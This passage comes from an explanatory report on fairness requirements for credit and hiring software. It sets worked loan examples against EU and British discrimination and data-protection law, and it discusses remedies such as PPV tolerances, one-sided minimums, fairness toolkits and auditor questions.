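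For population 2, d is 0.36 under PPV parity, 0.20 under statistical parity and 0.17 under equal opportunity, all far above the limit of 0.05. If the bank kept to that limit, with thresholds of 0.275 for group 0 and 0.325 for group 1, it would lend to 70 per cent of group 0 and 90 per cent of group 1. The gap would narrow only from 26 percentage points to 20. Even this rule might fail, because the Court also requires that individual circumstances be able to change the result, which software with two fixed thresholds does not allow. An upper-bound rule fails more clearly, because it rejects people for being better qualified.

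*Badeck* is a more promising route for institutions because the Court accepted ways of judging merit that tend to favour women, such as ignoring career delays caused by caring for children. It also let employers count seniority only as far as it affects ability to do the job. Such criteria change how merit is measured for everybody instead of lowering the standard for one sex. For a lender or employer with a biased score, the equivalent is to improve the score and keep one threshold.

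### Whether a fairness correction is positive action

Some legal scholars compare group fairness measures to quotas. When base rates differ, an institution that enforces statistical parity or equalised odds has to treat some people differently even though they have the same score. On this view, the Court's strict conditions for preferences apply to most fairness corrections, and few would meet them.

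Weerts and colleagues reply that the comparison assumes the uncorrected system is neutral, which it may not be for three reasons.

The data may measure the wrong thing. If past recruiters underrated women, a model that predicts recruiters' decisions will repeat their bias, and correcting it only gives women the treatment they should have had. The model may also be less accurate for one group, which developers can sometimes fix by giving that group more weight in training, without making anybody else worse off. The decision rule also reflects a choice about whom to help. Austria's employment service used predictions to give extra support to jobseekers with middling prospects, and less to those with the best or worst prospects. Sweden used similar predictions to support those with the worst prospects. Few people would object to Sweden's upper-bound rule, because jobseekers with the best prospects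 need the help least.

A Dutch case supports this argument. The dating app Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as others, which is close to statistical parity. The institute answered in 2023 that the adjustment would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to take measures. But the institute's opinions do not bind courts, and recommending a profile differs from awarding a job or a loan.

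The argument is convincing when scores contain errors, but it does not extend to the two loan rules, because the scores in populations 2 and 3 are correct and PPV parity has no error to fix. If a group's scores were too low, PPV parity could add to the harm.

Weerts and colleagues also accept that an institution needs outside evidence of mismeasurement, since a gap between groups in the data may be an error or may accurately reflect an unequal society. They warn that equalising selection rates is a crude remedy because it does not identify which people the bias affected and may overcorrect, in which case it could become positive action.

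### British law

The Equality Act 2010 covers England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has its own legislation. Section 13 defines direct discrimination much as EU law does. The general defence that the treatment was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim applies only to age, so a lender that set thresholds by sex or race could not use it.

Good intentions are not a defence either. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), decided under an earlier law, the House of Lords ruled against a council that let pensioners swim free. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife did not.

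Section 19 prohibits indirect discrimination unless it is proportionate. Since 2024, section 19A has also protected people who suffer the same disadvantage as the affected group without belonging to it. Masked candidates who lose under group-blind rules may therefore have a claim in Britain. In the earlier example, if the higher threshold for long credit records put the advantaged group at a particular disadvantage, an applicant from the other group who also had a long record could sue as well.

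*Equality Act 2010, Section 159* lets employers prefer someone from a disadvantaged or under-represented group when they recruit or promote, on three conditions:

- the person must be as qualified as the rival candidate;
- the employer must not have a policy of preferring people with that characteristic;
- the preference must be a proportionate way to reduce the disadvantage or under-representation.

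According to the official notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, being "as qualified" covers suitability, competence and performance as well as academic results. A police force with few ethnic minority officers may prefer a minority candidate over equally qualified candidates if it has also considered their merits. An employer that hires a woman over a better-qualified man because it employs few women discriminates unlawfully.

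A lower threshold for one group is a standing policy, so it would break the second condition however close the thresholds were. British employers can use section 159 to choose between particular candidates, but not to set a rule for everyone. The Act is stricter here than the approach that Weerts and colleagues suggest for EU law.

Section 159 applies only to work. Lending would come under section 158, which allows proportionate measures to reduce a disadvantage, meet a group's needs or increase its participation. One example in the notes is a school that runs extra maths classes for white boys who are falling behind. Whether a measure is proportionate depends on how serious the disadvantage is and whether the institution could tackle it in other ways. Section 158 does not require equal qualifications, so a bank might use it to defend a slightly lower threshold for a group with poor access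 to credit, but could hardly use it to defend a rule that reduces that group's access.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

An institution can't compare its treatment of ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats as a special category with extra protection. Religion, health and sexual orientation are also special categories, but sex and age are not.

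The EU's AI Act originally let only the providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop them, use special category data to detect and correct bias. Systems used for credit assessment, hiring and school admissions generally count as high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this provision with Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. Article 4a extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system. The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the data be necessary, but the legislators restored the test of "strict necessity", according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

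To meet that test, an institution must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the data it uses, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period.

These conditions suit auditing or retraining a model much better than applying a race-specific threshold. To apply such a threshold, the bank would need the race of every new applicant for as long as the rule was in use, whereas a group-blind rule needs such data only for a sample of people. The bank would also have to show that unequal repayment rates are a bias likely to harm people's rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, but in population 2 they result from applying one threshold to accurate scores. Article 4a permits the use of data but does not exempt anyone from discrimination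 law.

The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit and employment, including the duty to examine training data for bias, until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As of December 2026, Article 4a therefore lets a bank look for bias, but the AI Act does not yet require the developer of its credit model to do so.

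Britain is outside the AI Act. Its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity to monitor equal treatment, but that permission does not cover decisions about particular people.

### Automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions that significantly affect people only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent or specific legal authority. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the score plays an important part in whether a bank lends. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having an employee approve whatever the score implies.

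The article has a stricter rule for special category data. An automated decision may use such data only with safeguards, and only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Software that applied a different threshold to each ethnic group would need to meet this condition as well as comply with discrimination law, and few applicants would knowingly consent to a higher threshold.

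The EU may change these rules, but a proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process at the start of July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosens the British version of Article 22 but keeps tighter conditions for decisions that rely on special category data.

### What an institution would have to show

Once an applicant presents facts that suggest discrimination, both EU and British law require the institution to prove that it did not discriminate. The table applies when the groups are sexes or ethnic groups.

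| Rule | Likely claim | What the institution would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold for the disadvantaged group, or an upper bound for one group | Direct discrimination | That a specific exception applies, which is very unlikely |
| Lower threshold for the disadvantaged group | Direct discrimination | An existing disadvantage, nearly equal merit, individual assessment and proportionality; in British recruitment, equal merit and no standing policy |
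| Group-blind rule tuned to parity | Indirect discrimination, or direct if the features stand in for the group | A legitimate aim and no less harmful way to achieve it |
| Single threshold | Indirect discrimination | That the score predicts the outcome and the threshold suits the institution's needs |

Much of this rests on analogy, because the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on thresholds that software sets separately for each group. Its four decisions on preferences concern women in public employment, so courts might allow more or less freedom in lending, or for ethnic groups. The Court has also never said how close two scores must be to count as substantially equivalent. Weerts and colleagues ask whether hiring a woman with a score of 0.90 over a man with 0.92 would be positive action at all. The answer may depend on how precise the scores are, because a gap of 0.02 means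 little if the model's estimates are often wrong by 0.05.

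## Preventing and repairing perverse rules

An institution can detect most of these rules before using them, with a few counts from data it already holds. The person who approves the system should check the recorded outcomes first, because errors in them distort every later check.

### Check what the records measure

The loan examples assumed that the bank knows who repaid. Real records can mislead because they measure the wrong thing. Baumann describes a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for medical need, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Records can also measure the right thing but contain more errors for one group than another, which researchers call label bias. For instance, doctors miss heart disease more often in women than in men.

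In *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* (2025), Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi consider a developer who enforces sufficiency for scores on such records, so that a given score means the same chance of recorded success in every group. They prove that if error rates differ between groups, scores that meet this requirement for the recorded outcomes will generally violate it for the true ones.

Suppose a bank's records list a quarter of group B's repaid loans as defaults, while group A's records are correct. The bank adjusts its scores until, in each group, 60 per cent of people with a score of 0.6 are recorded as having repaid. In group A, 60 per cent of these people actually repay, but in group B, 0.60/0.75 = 80 per cent do. People in group B therefore have to be much more likely to repay to get the same score, and no test that uses the same records will detect this. PPV parity has the same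 flaw, since equal recorded repayment rates of 60 per cent would mean true rates of 60 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B.

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty during training that corrects for each group's error rate. On eight datasets, it reduced the gap between groups by up to 7.2 percentage points without a significant loss of accuracy. In one test, they took data on who passes the bar exam and added errors to one group's records. Standard training left an average gap of 10.8 points. The penalty cut this to 7.2, compared with 1.8 for training on the correct records.

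The method requires knowing how often each group's records are wrong, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can generally work this out from the records alone. It also assumes that errors depend only on a person's group and true outcome. The approver should therefore ask for an independent check, such as tracing a random sample of recorded defaults in each group. If the groups' error rates turn out to be equal, enforcing sufficiency on the recorded outcomes is safe.

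*How to be fair?* (2024) offers a test of whether a dataset could come from a population that satisfies statistical parity but whose records are biased. It finds this improbable for one example dataset and possible for another. Such a test can rule out label bias as the whole explanation for a gap but cannot confirm it, because a real difference between the groups could produce the same data.

The approver should also check that people with higher scores succeed more often within each group. Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, point out that calibrated scores do not guarantee this. They give an algorithm that changes the scores as little as possible to restore the right order. In tests on US census data, it often did so with only slightly coarser scores and slightly longer shortlists.

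### Test the groups before optimising

If the institution plans to require PPV parity, it should next compute each group's size, base rate and PPV at the break-even threshold. If the group with the lower base rate also has the lower PPV, parity will usually raise that group's threshold. If the institution plans to require equal opportunity, it should compare true positive rates instead, because the group with the higher true positive rate may lose places.

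The institution should then check whether the lowest PPV is at least as high as the highest base rate. This condition, Zeng and colleagues' Condition 4.1, rules out an upper-bound rule. Their algorithm for PPV parity checks it first. If the condition fails, the algorithm computes no thresholds and recommends another fairness measure.

Population 3 fails the check by 0.086, since the large group's PPV is 0.514 and the small group's base rate is 0.60. If the bank may let the two PPVs differ by that much, it can keep the large group's threshold at 0.30 and lend to everyone in the small group. The bank then never gains from an upper-bound rule, however small the small group is.

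The check is unreliable for small groups. In a group of 200 people, an estimated base rate of 0.60 has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Zeng and colleagues suggest allowing some slack or using a formal statistical test.

### Compare decisions score by score

After optimising, the institution should tabulate the share of people selected in each score band, separately for each group, with and without the fairness requirement. This is the table for population 3.

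| Score | Large group: no requirement | Large group: PPV parity | Small group: no requirement | Small group: PPV parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 51% | 22% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12% |
| All | 65% | 55% | 92% | 84% |

In a sensible rule, the percentages never fall as the score rises. The last column falls from 100 to 12, which reveals the upper-bound rule. The bottom row shows that both groups get fewer loans than before, which is reason enough to ask who benefits, but it doesn't reveal that rule.

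The same table shows the lotteries that sufficiency can require, because they select some people in a low band while rejecting some in a high one. A higher threshold for the disadvantaged group appears as a difference between the groups' columns. In population 2, for instance, PPV parity would reject everyone in group 0 who scores between 0.2 and 0.4 but accept everyone in group 1 who scores in that range.

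### Allow a gap instead of exact parity

The easiest repair is to let the two PPVs differ slightly. In population 3, as mentioned earlier, a gap of 0.05 is just enough to remove the upper-bound rule. If the bank lends to everyone in the small group, the large group's PPV must then be at least 0.55. The share of the large group that scores above a threshold t and would repay is

0.4 − 4t³ + 6t⁴ − 2.4t⁵.

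Dividing this by the share of the group that scores above t, which is 1 − 6t² + 8t³ − 3t⁴, gives the PPV. The PPV reaches 0.55 at t = 0.361. The bank then makes 1,088 loans to the large group and earns 2,720 from them. It earns another 600 from the small group, for a total of 3,320.

The bank would not do better by refusing some of the small group's top scorers. If it lowered both PPVs by 0.01, it would gain about 30 in the large group but lose about 36 in the small one. The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps.

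| Permitted gap in PPV | Large group: who gets a loan | Small group: who gets a loan | Top scorers refused in the small group | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0.356 | Below 0.81 | 32 | 3,145 |
| 0.02 | Above 0.361 | Below 0.87 | 18 | 3,213 |
| 0.04 | Above 0.363 | Below 0.93 | 5 | 3,284 |
| 0.05 | Above 0.361 | Everyone | 0 | 3,320 |
| 0.08 | Above 0.313 | Above 0.09 | 0 | 3,383 |
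| No limit | Above 0.300 | Above 0.30 | 0 | 3,398 |

At a gap of 0.04, the bank rejects the small group's five best applicants to earn about 3 more than it would by lending to everyone in that group. Software that maximises profit would make this choice, though few managers would do so knowingly.

A tolerance mainly helps the small group's strongest applicants, and it costs the bank less than any version of exact parity. It does little for the large group until the allowed gap is well above 0.05. The gap needed also depends on group sizes. If the small group had 100 members instead of 200, the bank would abandon the upper-bound rule only at an allowed gap of about 0.07. An institution that copies a tolerance from elsewhere may therefore find it too small.

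### Decisions that move back and forth

Nachum and Jiang (2019) showed in *Group-based Fair Learning Leads to Counter-intuitive Predictions* that tightening a fairness requirement often doesn't push each person's decision in only one direction. As the permitted gap shrinks, the same person can go from rejection to acceptance and back to rejection.

A simple example uses statistical parity and a score that ranks people badly in both groups. In the first group, 60 per cent of the people in the bottom half of scores succeed, everyone in the next quarter fails, and everyone in the top quarter succeeds. In the second group, everyone in the middle half succeeds and everyone else fails. Without a parity requirement, the most accurate thresholds are 0.75 for the first group and 0.25 for the second. Under exact parity, the best threshold is 0.25 for both. The first group's best threshold is 0.15 if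 selection rates may differ by 10 percentage points, and 0.75 if they may differ by 50. Someone in that group with a score of 0.2 is therefore accepted under the 10-point limit but rejected under exact parity and under the 50-point limit.

Nachum and Jiang also ran tests on real data about incomes, crime in US communities and COMPAS defendants, under statistical parity and equal opportunity. Thresholds moved back and forth in most cases. The average prediction for whole groups often moved back and forth too in simple models trained with the fairness requirement built in.

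They prove that the problem cannot arise under these two measures if the scores are exactly right for each group and the institution may draw lots at the threshold. The guarantee does not extend to PPV parity, as population 3 shows. The scores there are exact, yet an applicant in the large group with a score of 0.358 gets a loan under exact parity, is refused when the allowed gap is 0.02 to 0.05, and gets one again at 0.08. A small tolerance lets the bank keep more of the small group's best customers, but only by holding the large group to a slightly higher standard.

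An institution should compute its rule at several tolerances before choosing one, and should choose it for a reason it can state publicly. Otherwise, setting the tolerance at 0.02 rather than 0.08 could decide a person's application without anyone having intended it.

### Other remedies

The next table compares a tolerance of 0.05 with other remedies in population 3. The two minimum requirements are illustrative values.

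| Rule | Loans to the large group | Loans to the small group | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1,303 | 183 | 3,398 |
| Exact PPV parity | 1,105 | 168 | 3,145 |
| The same, without upper-bound rules | 816 | 200 | 3,049 |
| PPV gap of at most 0.05 | 1,088 | 200 | 3,320 |
| PPV of at least 0.55 in each group | 1,088 | 183 | 3,333 |
| Equal opportunity | 1,356 | 148 | 3,363 |
| True positive rate of at least 0.90 in each group | 1,488 | 183 | 3,349 |

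**Forbidding upper-bound rules** protects the small group's best applicants and is easy to explain. But the disadvantaged group loses nearly 300 loans as a result, so this should not be the only change.

The institution can use a **one-sided requirement**, which sets a minimum that each group must reach instead of making two rates equal. It then gains nothing by making results worse for the group that is ahead. With a minimum PPV of 0.55, the small group keeps its ordinary threshold of 0.30, and the bank no longer makes bad loans just to lower an average. However, the large group's threshold still rises to 0.361.

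A minimum true positive rate lowers thresholds rather than raising them. If the bank must lend to at least 90 per cent of those who would repay in each group, the large group's threshold falls to about 0.25. That group gets 185 more loans than with no requirement, nobody loses a loan, and the bank's profit falls by 49, or 1.4 per cent. But only about 27 per cent of the extra borrowers repay, so the rule could hurt many of the people it is meant to help. The bank also has to estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid.

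**Changing the measure.** Equal opportunity costs the bank only 35. Compared with no requirement, it gives the large group 53 more loans and the small group 35 fewer. The people in the small group who lose loans all have scores between 0.30 and 0.46. Equal opportunity can fail in the way described earlier when the disadvantaged group's scores are very unequal.

It can also fail when several lenders adopt it. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tenneholtz (2025) describe two lenders that each use their own model for one group but buy the same model for the other. Suppose every model rejects 20 per cent of the people who would repay, so each lender satisfies equal opportunity. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated in the first group, both lenders reject only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the people who would repay. In the second group, both lenders reject the same 20 per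 cent because they share a model. In experiments with data from the online platform Lending Club, they found that making each lender fairer often made the market as a whole less fair.

**Better information.** *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) found that a score's meaning differed less between groups as its developers used more training data and features. That alone does not produce PPV parity, but better information also separates good risks from bad ones, which usually raises a group's PPV.

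Suppose better data spread out the large group's scores from Beta(2,3) to Beta(1,1.5), keeping the average at 0.40. The group's PPV at a threshold of 0.30 rises from 0.51 to 0.58. Under exact parity, the bank now lends to everyone in the small group and to people in the large group who score above 0.33, so it no longer uses an upper-bound rule. Expected profit rises from 3,145 to about 3,866, so the bank gains if the data costs less than about 721. Better data about the small group alone would not have helped, because that group's base rate would still be well above the large group's PPV. Collecting better data also takes time and may intrude on people's privacy.

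An institution that wants more good loans to reach a disadvantaged group can build that goal into its objective by counting those loans as worth more. Suppose the bank raises the value of each repaid loan in the large group from 7 to 9.2. Its threshold for that group becomes 3/(9.2 + 3) = 0.246, almost the same as under the minimum true positive rate of 0.90.

Such a bonus always produces ordinary thresholds, because a stronger applicant in a group is always worth more than a weaker one. The institution must also state how much profit it would give up for each additional good loan. That openness is an advantage in public debate, but people may never agree on the number, and too large a bonus leads to loans that harm borrowers.

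Of these remedies, better information and an explicit goal address the causes most directly. If a regulator insists on comparing PPVs, allowing a tolerance or setting a minimum is much safer than requiring exact parity. Remedies that set different thresholds for different groups are still subject to the legal limits on group-aware rules, even when they help the disadvantaged group.

### What common software does

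Most popular fairness tools would not return the upper-bound rule in population 3, but the reasons are only somewhat reassuring. ThresholdOptimizer, part of the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, sets thresholds for each group. Its documentation lists statistical parity, equalised odds and parity of the four error and success rates among people with the same outcome. It does not offer PPV or FOR parity. The documentation for another toolkit, socialfoundations' *Constraints*, lists a similar set, all with an adjustable tolerance.

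Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer can return a reversed rule if the user turns on the "flip" option, which lets it select people below a score instead of above it. The option is now off by default, but it was on in an older version. According to the user guide, a flipped threshold means the scores do not rank people as expected, and someone should inspect any such case. This advice is sound for statistical parity and equal opportunity, where the best rule for accurate scores selects the highest scorers. Under PPV parity, however, a reversed rule can be optimal even if the scores are perfect.

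A more common surprise is a rule that decides some cases by lottery. In the guide's example, Fairlearn equalises odds across racial groups when predicting which hospital patients will be readmitted. The rule ignores the scores of 45 per cent of Asian patients and 7 per cent of Caucasian patients, and predicts readmission for a random 51 per cent of those patients. The guide warns that this can amount to levelling down and that some settings do not permit random decisions. Fairlearn 0.13.0, dated October 2025 in piwheels' *fairlearn*, added a tolerance setting, but not for equalised odds.

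*OxonFair* (Delaney, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that can limit differences in PPV. The toolkit searches only for rules that select people above a threshold in each group, so it cannot return an upper-bound rule. In population 3, a user who asked for exact parity would see thresholds of about 0.44 and 0, but not what the large group had lost because of the requirement. The toolkit also lets users set minimum true positive rates and their own payoffs, so it can apply several of the remedies above.

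An institution is therefore most likely to encounter an upper-bound rule if it writes its own optimiser, or adapts research code such as Baumann and colleagues published, and lets the optimiser consider any selection of people.

The institution should test the rule on new data, whatever tool it uses. Delaney and colleagues applied a training method from Fairlearn to a model that predicts incomes. The gap in true positive rates was zero on the training data but 8.8 percentage points on new data. OxonFair, which chose its thresholds on data not used in training, left a gap of 1.1 points.

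### Questions for an auditor

*BiMi Sheets* (2025) proposes a standard information sheet for methods that reduce bias. The sheet for OxonFair, for example, states which fairness measures it supports and that it can guess people's groups when it does not know them. An auditor can request such a sheet from a developer, but it describes the method rather than its effects on particular applicants. The auditor should also ask the institution:

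- How often are the recorded outcomes wrong in each group, and who checked?
- Why should this rate be equal across groups, and what good is that meant to do?
- What were each group's size, base rate and PPV before the requirement applied?
- Does anyone lose to a member of the same group with a lower score? If so, how many people, and by how much?
- Whose decisions changed because of the requirement, and did the group it was meant to help get more of what it wanted?
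- Which decisions would change if the permitted gap were a few points larger or smaller?
- Could the software have returned a reversed rule or a lottery, or did its settings exclude them?
- Do the results hold for people whose data played no part in setting the thresholds?
- What would the institution tell a rejected applicant who asked for the true reason?
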